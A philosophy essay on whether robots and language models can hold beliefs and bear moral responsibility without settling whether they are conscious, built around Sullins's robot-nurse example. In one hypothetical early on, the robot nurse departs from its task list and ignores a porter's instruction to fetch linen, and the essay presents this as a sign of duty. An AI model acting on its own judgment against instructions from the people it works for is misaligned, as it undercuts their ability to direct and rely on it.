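# Ascribing beliefs and responsibilities to robots without settling whether they are conscious

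## The robot nurse and the argument from apparent duty

Artificial moral agency is the idea that a machine, whether a robot or a computer program, could do wrong and perhaps bear responsibility for it. The debate has focused largely on consciousness. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe 2020) distinguishes two rival views, which it calls standard and functionalist. On the standard view, a moral agent must be rational, free and conscious, which seems to rule machines out. On the functionalist view, behaving and reacting in the right ways is enough.

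In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2006), the philosopher John Sullins took the functionalist side. His central example is a robot that does the work of a nurse, and he asks whether a human nurse's moral duties to patients carry over to it. Sullins argues that the robot is a moral agent if it fills a social role that carries responsibilities and if we can make sense of its behavior only by ascribing to it the "belief" that it has a duty to care for its patients. This holds even if the belief is "merely apparent" and the robot has no claim to consciousness, a soul or a mind.

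The article appeared in December 2006, and its abstract sets out three requirements for moral agency. Sullins later revised the text, citing work from 2009 and answering a criticism that the roboticist Ronald Arkin made in 2007. The quotations here come from that revision. The article also appeared as a chapter, *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* (2011), in the collection *Machine Ethics*.

Sullins says little about how such a nurse would behave. Suppose one on a night ward finds a patient hiding a tablet instead of swallowing it. The robot puts off its next delivery, asks why, learns that the tablets make the patient sick, and reports this to the doctor, although none of this is on its task list. When a porter tells it to fetch linen, it stays until somebody else arrives. These actions look unconnected unless an observer thinks of the robot as believing that it owes this patient care. An observer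 who does can predict them all, and can make a fair guess at what the robot will do tomorrow for a different patient with a different problem.

### Sullins's three questions

According to Sullins, a robot is a moral agent if, at a reasonable "level of abstraction", it is significantly autonomous, its behaviour is intentional, and it is in a position of responsibility. Sullins takes the phrase "level of abstraction" from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. It means, roughly, how detailed a description of the system one is using.

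Sullins uses "autonomy" in the engineering sense, meaning that no other agent directly controls the machine. This excludes telerobots, which a person steers from a distance, and a robot nurse while a human operator has taken over its controls. Autonomy in this sense does not require any stronger kind of free will, and Sullins doubts that humans have radical autonomy either. The better a machine is at achieving its goals, the more agency it has. Sullins points out that bacteria and computer viruses are also autonomous, so autonomy alone does not make something a responsible agent.

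Selmer Bringsjord, one of the opponents Sullins answers, thinks that no robot can have the kind of will that moral agency requires. His laboratory has a robot called PERI that either holds on to a globe or drops it, with dropping standing in for a wrong act. PERI's program determines which it does. Adding a random element would make PERI unpredictable, but chance would then determine the outcome, and the robot still would not have chosen it. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape human choices in much the same way, so the objection would rule out moral agency in people too. Behdadi and Munthe similarly argue that a condition that excludes machines because somebody designed them will have trouble including humans. Their argument seems right, but it shows only that having a program does not by itself disqualify a machine. Some programs may still be too simple for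 moral agency, and PERI's, with its two outcomes, surely is.

Sullins uses "intentionality" to mean acting on an intention, whereas philosophers often use it for the way a thought is *about* something. Sullins tests for it by looking at behaviour from the outside. The behaviour must be complex enough that an observer has to explain it with everyday psychology, by saying that the robot means to help or to harm, and the acts must look deliberate. Nobody has to show that the robot has intentions in a stricter sense, because nobody can prove that of humans either. Daniel Dennett, writing about the fictional computer HAL, required more before calling a machine culpable. It would also need beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Sullins reports that condition without adopting it, but does require the parties to an interaction to have comparable intentionality and free will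 at the level at which they deal with one another. A robot that seems purposeful for ten minutes at a bedside and then starts repeating itself would presumably not meet this requirement.

Responsibility matters most for the robot nurse, but Sullins states the requirement in several ways. He says the robot must be in a position of responsibility, and its behaviour must make sense only if we assume it *has* a responsibility to some other moral agent. He also says we must ascribe to it the *belief* that it has this duty, and its programming must be complex enough that it *understands* its part in what the health system owes the patient. These are different conditions. A hospital can put a machine in a position of responsibility by decree. A heart monitor is in such a position, in a sense, but has no beliefs. A robot might also act as though it owed a patient care when nobody had given it the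 job. In the nurse passage, Sullins requires both a role that really carries duties and behaviour that points to a belief in them, and this combined requirement is the one worth testing.

Sullins did not think any machine of the time would pass, because a robot that understood its role in this way was not "currently on offer". That verdict stands in the revised text, so Sullins held it in 2009 or later. Lesser machines would deserve some consideration (one would need a good reason to destroy them), but not treatment as moral equals. Most of the blame for what they did would go to their owners and operators, as it does with guard dogs. In closing lines that sound bolder, Sullins calls even the modest robots of the day "moral agents of a sort" at some levels of abstraction. The two claims are consistent only if moral agency comes in degrees, as Sullins's talk of a "full" moral agent suggests.

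Hospitals now use robots that do part of a nurse's work. Nurabot, which Foxconn built with Kawasaki Heavy Industries, moves around wards by itself, delivers medication and guides patients, according to Digital Watch's *Nurabot to assist nurses with routine tasks*. NVIDIA (2026), which supplies some of the technology, announced that the robot had moved from pilot programmes to clinical operation in Taiwan, and estimated that it frees two to three hours a day for frontline nurses by taking over transport and logistics. The nurses spend that time on direct patient care. Sullins's example involves a patient under the machine's direct care, but Nurabot leaves that part of the job to people. A delivery schedule and a map of the building explain much of what it does.

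Nurabot runs partly on a language model, an AI system that learns to predict text and that developers usually train further to converse and act. Sullins did not know of such systems, but he remarked that the argument extends to software "bots". A program that has no body and only answers patients' messages can raise the same questions as a wheeled robot.

### Agents, patients and two kinds of consciousness

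A moral agent, in the sense used here, is a being that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Semler (2025) uses a similar definition in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes a thinner usage, borrowed from software engineering, in which questions of responsibility and rights do not arise. Sullins uses a stronger sense than this, in which full moral agents have rights as well as responsibilities but need not be persons.

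A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake or, as Behdadi and Munthe put it, one that is capable of being wronged. Newborn babies are moral patients, though nobody considers them moral agents, and a nurse on a neonatal ward has duties to them. Sullins's formula is therefore slightly too narrow, because it refers to a responsibility to some other moral *agent*. It should cover anyone who can be owed something.

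"Consciousness" is ambiguous, and the standard distinction comes from Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to stub a toe. Information is access conscious in a system if the system can use it to reason and to guide what it says and does. Suppose a robot nurse registers a patient's allergy to penicillin. If it can take the allergy into account when it handles a new prescription, mention it to the doctor and recall it the next morning, then the information is access conscious in the robot, or nearly so. This doesn't settle whether the robot feels anything. Without a qualifier, "consciousness" normally means phenomenal consciousness.

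Philosophers distinguish access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness by imagining a zombie, a being that functions just as a human does but feels nothing. In Semler's illustration, it touches a hot stove, screams and pulls its hand away, but feels no pain. A zombie nurse would also answer call bells and express worry about a patient's fever. It would be just as much a moral agent as its human colleague by Sullins's three questions. Semler takes access consciousness to be plainly necessary for moral agency and disputes only the need for phenomenal consciousness. Sullins's argument is best taken the same way, because a robot that could not use what it registered about a patient to guide its actions would hardly behave like a nurse.

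Nobody can currently determine whether a machine is phenomenally conscious, because experts disagree about which features consciousness requires. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that neither introspection, conceptual analysis nor near-term science can settle the question. Behavioural tests can't settle it either, because they need known cases for calibration and, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out, there is no confirmed case of a conscious AI.

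### From apparent duty to responsibility

Sullins does not lay the reasoning out premise by premise. A reconstruction needs four:

1. One can properly ascribe beliefs to a machine while leaving open whether it is conscious.
2. A belief about duty is the best explanation of some machine behaviour.
3. A machine whose behaviour has that explanation, and which is autonomous and holds a role that carries duties, is a moral agent.
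4. People may treat a moral agent as responsible for what it does.

If all four premises hold, people may treat some machines as responsible before anyone knows whether those machines feel anything. How interesting this conclusion is depends on which machines "some" covers in the second premise. If it covers machines that engineers might build one day, the conclusion is about what is possible, and Sullins could claim little more in 2009. Applying the conclusion to a machine now in use requires evidence about how that machine behaves and why.

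The second premise is weaker than Sullins's own condition, which requires behaviour that one can make sense of *only* by ascribing the belief. Taken literally, this condition would exclude almost all behaviour, because an engineer can in principle trace whatever a robot did through its code and sensor readings, and a neuroscientist might do the same for a human nurse. Sullins avoids this problem with the proviso about levels of abstraction. For a nurse, the reasonable level is that of wards and patients, where nobody mentions circuits. But even at that level, there are other possible explanations. The robot that stayed with its patient may have been working through a checklist for refused medication, copying what it had learned nurses do in such cases, or acting in whatever way had earned it good ratings before. The belief about duty has to explain the behaviour better than these alternatives,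 by predicting more or by covering new cases without ad hoc changes. The argument is therefore an inference to the best explanation. Such an inference can be strong, but its strength is a matter of degree and a better explanation can later overturn it, which the phrase "the only way to make sense of it" does not suggest.

A second shift, from apparent belief to real agent, is harder to excuse. The robot's belief may be merely apparent, but the abstract of the 2006 paper refers to *real* moral agents, and Sullins expressly denies that the morality of robot care is an illusion or only partly there. It is unclear how an apparent belief could make the robot a real agent.

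One could change what "moral agent" means, so that the appearance suffices. Semler calls accounts like Sullins's highly revisionary because they admit machines by offering new, more inclusive criteria, and someone who held the old criteria has been given no reason to drop them. Or one could fall back on the "as if" approach that Behdadi and Munthe find in Johansson's work. If something shows the outward signs that we ordinarily take to indicate beliefs and desires, we should treat it as if it had them. This leaves the ordinary concept alone but provides only a rule of conduct, which might be wise to follow even if a robot nurse is not a moral agent.

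A better reading starts from Sullins's remark, shortly after "merely apparent", that the beliefs, "or programs", must be motivational when the machine works through a moral problem. Something in the robot must therefore play the role that a belief about duty plays in a human nurse. A doll that plays the recorded words "I am here to look after you" has an apparent belief in the plain sense, and so does a puppet with a hidden operator, but the belief doesn't move either of them to do anything. If Sullins meant this, "apparent" was a poor choice of word. The point would be that the belief can lack whatever consciousness might add and still count, which is the first premise. Theories of belief differ over whether this is true.

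*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, which cites Sullins's article, challenges the third premise directly. It grants for the sake of argument that machines could have the control and knowledge that responsibility requires, but still finds that they do not seem to qualify as moral agents. It lists personhood, consciousness and sensitivity to moral reasons among the conditions that philosophers often propose. Sullins has an answer on personhood and at least a position on consciousness, but sensitivity to moral reasons is harder for him to address. A robot might believe that it has a duty to a patient much as it believes that the linen room is on the third floor, as one more fact to plan around, and it is not obvious that such a belief would make it a moral agent.

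How hard it is to defend the fourth premise, which moves from agency to responsibility, depends on the definition of a moral agent. Semler includes the capacity to be responsible in the definition, so the fourth premise needs little further support and the argument depends almost entirely on the third. If a moral agent is instead anything that can do right or wrong, the third premise is easier to defend, but the fourth may be false. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson hold a view of this kind, which Behdadi and Munthe discuss. The Andersons argue that a machine could pick the right action in a dilemma and cite an acceptable principle for it without being responsible, because responsibility also requires intentionality and free will in some sense. A defender of the robot nurse can choose either definition but must use the same one in both premises.

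## Whether having a belief requires being conscious

The argument from apparent duty starts from the premise that one can properly ascribe beliefs to a machine while leaving open whether it is conscious. Programmers do this all the time, as when they say a system thinks a file is missing. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted to know when such talk is more than a figure of speech. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argues that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair it. Ascription is most useful when people don't know how a machine works, although it is most straightforward for machines they understand.

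McCarthy gives several reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program, even though someone with its complete code could in principle work out everything it will do without mentioning them. Someone with the code still usually can't observe the program's state at a given moment. A full simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and it would need a description of the surroundings that nobody has. Ascribing beliefs can also support general conclusions that no finite number of simulations would establish, and it makes repairs easier. If a robot nurse keeps bringing breakfast to an empty bed, a technician can guess that it believes the patient is still there, and then look for the source of the false belief.

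McCarthy's most notorious example is a thermostat with exactly three beliefs. It can believe that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, or that it is OK, and its goal is for the room to be OK. It has no beliefs about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything. McCarthy admits that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly to provoke. But he did use this way of thinking when the upstairs of his house got too hot. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Both guesses were wrong, because the trouble was a stuck valve, which shows that a claim about even a thermostat's beliefs can be definite enough to be false.

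McCarthy doubted that anyone could write one definition of belief to fit every machine. He instead offered criteria for judging a whole assignment of beliefs, which specifies the sentences a machine believes in each of its states. Under a good assignment, the machine's beliefs include the obvious consequences of its other beliefs, change sensibly as information comes in, and are mostly consistent. The machine should tend to do what it believes will achieve its goals, and it should believe what it asserts unless there is reason to think it is lying. If two assignments explain its behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better. McCarthy compared this to solving a cryptogram, where one can't prove that a solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the text is very short.

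None of these criteria refers to experience. McCarthy even explains awareness as belief in certain sentences. He wrote that an account of right and wrong for machines would presuppose a theory of belief that gave meaning to statements such as "it believed the action would harm someone". No machine of the time had beliefs of that kind, and McCarthy thought it unlikely that people should build one that did.

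Someone could agree that McCarthy's way of talking is legitimate by his own standard and still ask whether the machine really believes anything. Criteria for a good ascription don't explain what a belief is, so the answer depends on the theory of belief.

### Four theories of belief

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply the main theories to what they call language agents, programs that surround a language model with stored memories, goals and plans. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent keeps a record in English of what it has observed, which the language model uses to plan the agent's day. One agent began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into the plan.

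On a representationalist theory, to believe something is to have an internal representation that means it and has the right causal powers. The Smallville agents easily meet this condition, because the sentences in their files have meanings and affect what the agents do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that these agents have a language of thought, which is English. A robot nurse whose files include "bed 4, allergic to penicillin" would also meet the condition if the entry affected how it handled a prescription. The theory doesn't require the robot to feel anything. But it does presuppose that the entry means something in the robot, and not only to the people who can read it, which some opponents deny.

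Functionalists define a belief by its causal role, meaning what produces it and what it produces in combination with other states. To specify that role, David Lewis proposed collecting the truisms of everyday psychology, such as that people who want a thing and believe it is in the cupboard tend to open the cupboard, then joining them into one long sentence and replacing every mental term with a variable. The result, called a Ramsey sentence, has the form ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ; inputs, outputs). It means that there are states that relate to one another, to sensory input and to behaviour in all the ways the truisms describe. On this view, anything with such states has beliefs, whether they are states of neurons or of silicon. Psychofunctionalists instead take the causal role from the scientific psychology of humans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that a machine might fail that test because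 its architecture works so differently from a brain's. But a machine with the right architecture would pass whether or not it felt anything.

Interpretivism is the view closest to Sullins's own reasoning. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do:

- From the physical stance, one starts from what the thing consists of and applies the laws of physics. A cook who foresees what will happen to a pot left on the burner is doing this in a small way.
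- From the design stance, one ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will do what its design is for. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips.
- From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess player uses this stance when expecting a computer to leave a knight alone because taking it would cost a rook.

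Dennett argues that anything is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour. On his view, there is no further fact, hidden inside, about whether it really believes. A robot nurse would therefore qualify by its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini borrow William Child's distinction between two versions of this view. Pure interpretivism holds that anything one can suitably interpret as having a belief has it, while supplemented interpretivism adds a further condition. Such a condition matters for whether thermostats have beliefs, but none of those Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss is about consciousness.

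Dispositionalists say that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. A nurse who believes that a patient is in danger is disposed to walk faster, to call a doctor, to conclude that the patient won't be discharged tomorrow, and to feel alarmed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call a theory wide if it includes dispositions to have experiences, such as the alarm, and narrow if it leaves them out. A machine that feels nothing can believe that the patient is in danger on a narrow theory, but on a wide theory it lacks part of what the belief consists in.

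Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends a wide theory that compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do, whatever kind of brain produces the pattern. A being with no experiences would have one important part of the pattern for belief but lack another, so it would be at best an in-between case of believing. To show that feelings count, he imagines that the nurse runs for the doctor and says all the right things but is inwardly delighted, or experiences nothing except the sound of a trumpet. Most people would then hesitate to say that the nurse believes the patient is in danger. He expects intuitions to diverge if the nurse has no experience at all.

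Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that they know of no argument from Schwitzgebel that a wide theory explains more than a narrow one. *Superficialism About Belief* does contain a practical argument. People ascribe beliefs to a friend partly to predict what she will do, but they also want to know what she inwardly thinks and feels, and a theory of belief should reflect what people want from the word. This is persuasive about friends but less so about a delivery robot, where people mainly want to know which ward it will go to. Schwitzgebel grants that people often care more about behaviour than about inner life, and he has no strong objection to defining belief by behaviour alone on practical grounds. Beliefs about duty may be a special case, though, because a patient who hears that the night nurse believes she owes him care may well want that belief to involve some inner thought or feeling.

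On Schwitzgebel's theory, the first premise is only partly true. One can say that the robot has much of what it takes to believe, but one can't call it a full believer while leaving its consciousness open, because full belief depends on consciousness. (To solve this, he proposes a second concept, "belief*", which drops the conscious part.) The other theories support the premise, and Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) rely on this kind of support in *Deflating Deflationism*. They argue that the ordinary practice of ascribing mental states to language models gives a reason to accept those ascriptions when the states are "metaphysically undemanding", though further evidence could defeat that reason. They count beliefs and desires as undemanding, but not phenomenal consciousness. This policy is sensible if beliefs are undemanding, but several philosophers think they are not.

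### Searle and the source of content

John Searle held that an unconscious state can have content only if it could, at least in principle, become conscious. He called this the connection principle. It relies on a distinction between content that a state has in its own right and content that people lend to it. A shopping list is about milk because people use it that way, whereas a thirsty man's desire for water is about water whether or not anybody interprets him. Searle thought that computer states have only the content people lend them, so on his view the robot's entry about penicillin is about penicillin only because the staff and the engineers take it that way.

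Searle's argument for the principle begins with the fact that people always think of things under some aspect. Suppose the patient in bed 4 is the mayor, but the nurse doesn't know it. She can believe that the patient in bed 4 needs water without believing that the mayor does. Searle calls this feature "aspectual shape" and considers it essential to a belief, so a belief with a different aspect is a different belief. He then argues that no outside description of behaviour or neurons can fully capture the aspect. The nurse would carry the same glass to the same man whichever of the two beliefs she had. Yet while she is asleep or thinking about something else, her belief exists only as neurons in a certain state. Searle says those neurons have one aspect rather than the other because they can produce a conscious thought, which has its aspect by itself. He concludes that an unconscious belief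 is a capacity of the brain to produce a conscious one.

If Searle is right, the first premise is false. A machine that could never be conscious would have no beliefs, and anyone unsure whether a machine could be conscious should be equally unsure whether it has beliefs.

The doubtful step in Searle's argument is the claim that only consciousness can fix the aspect. Behaviour also bears on it. A nurse who doesn't know that the patient in bed 4 is the mayor will ask where the mayor is when she is told he is thirsty. A robot with separate, unlinked records for bed 4 and the mayor would do much the same. Searle could reply that such behaviour is only evidence of an aspect and doesn't amount to having one. But then he needs a reason why only consciousness could amount to having one. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that his only reason is that he can't think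 of anything else. This is a little unfair to his reasoning about aspects, but it does describe the crucial step.

Gillett (1996), in *Searle and the "deep unconscious"*, answers Searle with Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions. Roughly, a state has its content because of what evolution or learning selected it to do. A honeybee's dance is about the location of nectar because such dances persisted by getting other bees to the nectar. This definition of content doesn't involve consciousness. If training a machine counts as selection, some of a robot nurse's states could have content that nobody assigned to them.

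Some philosophers claim, more broadly than Searle, that all content derives from experience. On their view, a visual experience presents a cup on a table just through what having that experience is like, and words, maps and unfelt beliefs are about cups only because of their links to such experiences. A robot that felt nothing would then have no content of its own, and a language model trained on human writing would at most have content borrowed from the writers.

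Psychologists explain much of what people do by representations that never become conscious, including the rules of grammar by which speakers understand their own language, and this is a problem for both views. Smithies (2012), in *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, agrees with Searle that nothing can believe without being capable of consciousness, but thinks this kind of evidence gives good reason to reject the link between consciousness and content. A defender of the link could reply that the psychologists' representations have content only in some thinner sense. The robot nurse would then have content in that sense too, and the defender would still have to show that this isn't enough for belief.

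Searle's phrase "in principle" is also hard to apply to machines. He allows that a person may still have a desire that a blockage in the brain keeps from becoming conscious, since the same brain state does become conscious in other people. With a new kind of robot, there may be no others to compare it with, and then nobody could say whether its states are blocked from consciousness or are not the kind that could ever be conscious.

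### From unfelt beliefs to believers that never feel

Smithies sets out an argument that a zombie, a being that duplicates a human believer in every functional respect but is never conscious, could have beliefs and reason from them. We can coherently conceive of a zombie, but not of a functional duplicate that lacks beliefs, so we can coherently conceive of a believer that is never conscious. Ned Block gives the example of Commander Data, the *Star Trek* android, who works as humans do at the level of everyday psychology but has a silicon brain. Block thinks it is an open question whether Data is conscious, but has no doubt that Data thinks. Smithies calls this separation of thought from experience perhaps the dominant view, but rejects it. He accepts that zombies are conceivable but denies that they must have beliefs.

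Imagining zombies can't settle whether belief requires consciousness, because what people say about a zombie's beliefs depends on what they already think a belief is. Ordinary human beliefs are a more promising place to start. A nurse believes that the linen room is on the third floor while she is talking to a patient about something else, and she goes on believing it in her sleep. She doesn't feel the belief at those times. Most of a person's beliefs are like this at any given moment, and as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe, few theories of belief have required an experience to accompany it. One might conclude that something that never feels anything can have beliefs.

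The sleeping nurse's belief doesn't show that a machine incapable of experience can have beliefs. Her state might count as a belief because it could give rise to an experience, just as dry sugar is soluble because it would dissolve in water. A machine that can have no experiences would then lack beliefs, as a pebble lacks solubility.

Searle and Smithies both think that only something that can be conscious can have beliefs. For Smithies, a belief is a disposition to produce conscious judgements, which have a feel although the belief itself does not. Two beliefs are of the same kind just when the judgements they are disposed to produce feel the same. Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, calls these dispositions "one-track", meaning that they have a single kind of outcome. Schwitzgebel instead thinks that a believer is disposed to do, think and feel all sorts of things.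 On either account, a person keeps the relevant dispositions while asleep, but a robot that can't be conscious lacks at least some of them.

The other side therefore needs a further premise, that the robot's state could share whatever makes the sleeping nurse's state a belief. The obvious candidate is the belief's role in her thought and action. When a patient needs clean sheets, her belief that the linen room is on the third floor guides her there without any conscious judgment about where it is. If a state in the robot guides it to the third floor in the same way, responds to the same evidence (such as a notice that the linen room has moved) and combines in the same way with the robot's other information, it is hard to see what that state lacks, except perhaps the conscious experience that can accompany a belief.

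Smithies replies that this begs the question. Beliefs ordinarily show themselves in both behaviour and conscious judgement, and he sees no reason why behaviour should be what defines them. He suspects that the preference for behaviour is a relic of behaviourism. He cites Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures rooted to the ground who think and care about the weather but cannot behave in any way, and who still seem to have beliefs. In *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, Smithies adds a madman, modelled on an example of Lewis's, who feels convinced of things although his convictions have none of the usual causes or effects. If both cases are coherent, a state can be a belief without playing the causal role that beliefs normally play.

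The two cases show at most that the usual causal role isn't *necessary* for belief. The first premise requires only that the role is *sufficient*, so neither case shows that the robot lacks beliefs. A person could hold that there are two ways to believe, by feeling convinced and by having a state that plays the right causal role. Smithies says his later argument aims to show that a feeling of conviction is enough for belief. He leaves the claim that belief requires at least a disposition to feel convinced to his earlier work.

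The earlier argument starts from the claim that beliefs can be rational or irrational. Marasoiu (2016), in *Rationality, Consciousness and Cognition*, sets out the supporting steps. First, every state with content that plays a rational role is open to introspection. Second, every state open to introspection is either conscious or is the state it is because of its relations to consciousness. The same is therefore true of every state with content that plays a rational role, including beliefs. Marasoiu finds the second step harmless, since nobody would want to deny that a belief could possibly come to mind.

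The assumption that introspection is conscious may be harmless for people, but not for machines. McCarthy says that a machine introspects when it forms beliefs about its own mental state. He thinks this should in principle be easier for a program than for a person, because the program's whole memory is available for inspection. A robot nurse that checks whether it knows a patient's blood group, finds that it doesn't and asks for it has done something like this, which requires access consciousness at most. If Smithies insists that real introspection is a conscious act, he assumes about machines what the argument was supposed to prove.

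Raleigh raises another problem for the argument in *Book Symposium*, a discussion of Smithies's later book. Smithies accepts unconscious representations because the best scientific theories include them. Raleigh wonders whether the same reason also supports calling a zombie rational. A scientist studying a zombie doctor would want to distinguish the diagnoses that followed from the test results from those that didn't, and would have trouble doing so without words like "rational". Smithies might reply that the word wouldn't apply literally. He can fairly distinguish beliefs from the unconscious rules of grammar, which aren't subject to rational criticism, since nobody is irrational because those rules fail to fit the rest of what she believes. But the robot's record of a penicillin allergy, unlike those rules, ought to fit the robot's other records and change when new results arrive. A robot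 that kept offering penicillin despite the record would be making a mistake that looks very much like irrationality.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that if an advanced alien species made contact, people could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while remaining unsure whether their minds had the right structure for consciousness. A follower of Smithies could answer that people would assume the aliens were conscious, and would stop ascribing beliefs to them if they found out otherwise. Perhaps some would, but it is hard to imagine people negotiating a treaty with the aliens no longer asking what they believe about it after learning that they feel nothing.

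The fact that most human beliefs go unfelt therefore does little to support the first premise. The support has to come from the claim that any state that functions as a belief is a belief. This claim seems more plausible than its rivals because it explains why people ascribe beliefs to one another even though they can't observe one another's minds. But anyone who says that a robot believes something, while leaving open whether it is conscious, disagrees with Searle and Smithies and partly with Schwitzgebel.

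### If thermostats believe

If a state counts as a belief just by playing the right role, McCarthy's thermostat may have beliefs. It is then unclear whether saying that a robot nurse has beliefs tells us anything about it.

McCarthy returned to the question in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), a draft for a popular magazine, where he compared the thermostat to the number one. People need the concept of number only because some sets have more than one member, but the number system works best if it includes one and even zero. The thermostat is likewise a limiting case for belief, and a stone corresponds to zero. McCarthy preferred to ascribe fewer beliefs, so he ascribed none to the stone, which does nothing that a belief would help to explain. Complexity alone doesn't justify ascribing beliefs either. A car is more complex than a thermostat, but McCarthy found it hard to ascribe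 any beliefs to a car.

For McCarthy, ascribing a belief to a machine conveys information only by distinguishing the state the machine is in from other states it could have been in. Saying that a thermostat believes the room is too cold picks out one state from three, while saying that a robot nurse believes a patient is hiding his tablets because they make him sick picks out one from an enormous number. Both ascriptions can be literally true, but we learn far more from the one about the nurse. Saying only that a machine "has beliefs", without saying which ones, therefore conveys almost no information and gives little support to an argument for moral agency.

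Dennett adds that the thermostat's beliefs are hardly about anything. It has no concept of heat, and the same mechanism connected to a different sensor could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so the most one should say is that it believes the A is too F. Suppose it also had an eye to notice shivering people, an ear to hear someone say how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and that it could choose its fuel and check for draughts. Each addition would make it harder to move the device to another job without rebuilding it, until heating this room was practically the only thing its states could be about. A dispenser that compares a number with a threshold is close to the simple thermostat, while a robot that connects a hidden tablet with nausea, and nausea with telling the doctor, is much closer to the elaborate one.

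Supplemented interpretivists add a condition that rules out beliefs in thermostats. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute to Dennett the condition that a thing has beliefs only if ascribing them explains it *better* than treating it as a physical system or an artefact would. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat explains nothing more to an engineer who understands it, so the thermostat doesn't meet the condition. Neither does Dennett's example of a lectern. Saying that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there predicts only that it won't move, which everybody already knew.

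The word "better" needs care because a clever enough observer might not need to ascribe beliefs to anyone. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the stock market by calculating the paths of particles. They can predict humans without ascribing beliefs to them, as engineers can with thermostats. He argues that they would still miss a real pattern. A broker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers or voice, all with the same effect on the market, and only someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires sees what these movements have in common. So an explanation is better if it brings out such a pattern, however clever the observer. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, sets a similar requirement, which he calls the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, prompted by many different sensations. The explanation that it wants food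 covers just those cases, and no single chemical explanation does. A thermostat does badly by this standard because one simple mechanism accounts for every switch it closes.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a further condition on belief to deal with puppets. Even an interpretivist would be reluctant to say that a marionette believes anything, however complicated its behavior. They think this is because the explanation of each of its actions includes the puppeteer's thoughts about that action. A robot nurse fails this condition while a human operator is steering it, which fits Sullins's demand for autonomy. The case is harder when a human nurse approves each of the robot's actions before it moves, because somebody's belief about the action is then among its causes. It would be strange if the robot lost its beliefs whenever someone checked its work, so the condition should probably depend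 on who worked out what to do, not on who merely allowed it.

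## Speaking of a robot's beliefs while leaving consciousness open

Hospital ward staff will talk about what their robot knows and thinks long before philosophers agree on a theory of belief. They will need to tell the next shift, for example, that it knows about a patient's penicillin allergy or wrongly thinks bed 4 is empty. Schwitzgebel and David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, have each coined a word that lets people use the vocabulary of belief to predict what a machine will do without claiming that it is conscious.

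### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel arrives at belief* by taking the conscious part out of his own account of belief. A system believes* something if it has the behavioural dispositions of a believer, plus any cognitive dispositions that one can spell out in terms of behaviour, such as a readiness to draw obvious conclusions. A language model's behaviour consists of text. Schwitzgebel gives five conditions for such a model, which are easiest to follow with an example, the belief* that Paris is the capital of France:

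- If someone asks the model directly, it consistently answers that Paris is the capital.
- It often brings the fact up when it is relevant to something else, for instance when a user asks which river runs through the French capital.
- It rarely denies the fact, professes ignorance of it, or denies something that plainly follows from it.
- It commonly draws conclusions from the fact and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is writing. It might tell a user who wants to see the French capital and the Eiffel Tower that one trip will do.
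- These tendencies are fairly stable unless the model receives evidence that the fact is false.

What follows from a fact depends on the model's other beliefs*, so nobody can check one belief* in isolation. The conditions are also vague because they include words like "rarely" and "commonly". Schwitzgebel considers this vagueness an advantage. Words for personality traits are vague in the same way, and an ascription only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand. A pharmacist who consults a model about doses needs a stricter standard for "rarely" than a quiz team does.

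By this standard, the models of early 2025 had few beliefs*. When Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes favoured one, sometimes the other, and sometimes declined to choose. In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, and its reply began with iron and ended with cobalt. He concluded that such models probably had no beliefs* on matters like these, but did have them on widely shared facts such as the capital of France, where their answers and inferences were very stable. He added that the situation was changing fast, so his conclusion applies only to the models of that time.

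Schwitzgebel describes a robot nurse's assistant that hands out pills. Yesterday it left the pills in a drawer, and somebody moved them while it was away. At pill time, it rolls to that drawer, and if anyone asks, it says the pills are in there. When it finds the drawer empty, it says they are supposed to be there and asks whether somebody moved them. Then it searches or calls for help, or at least doesn't offer the patient an empty hand.

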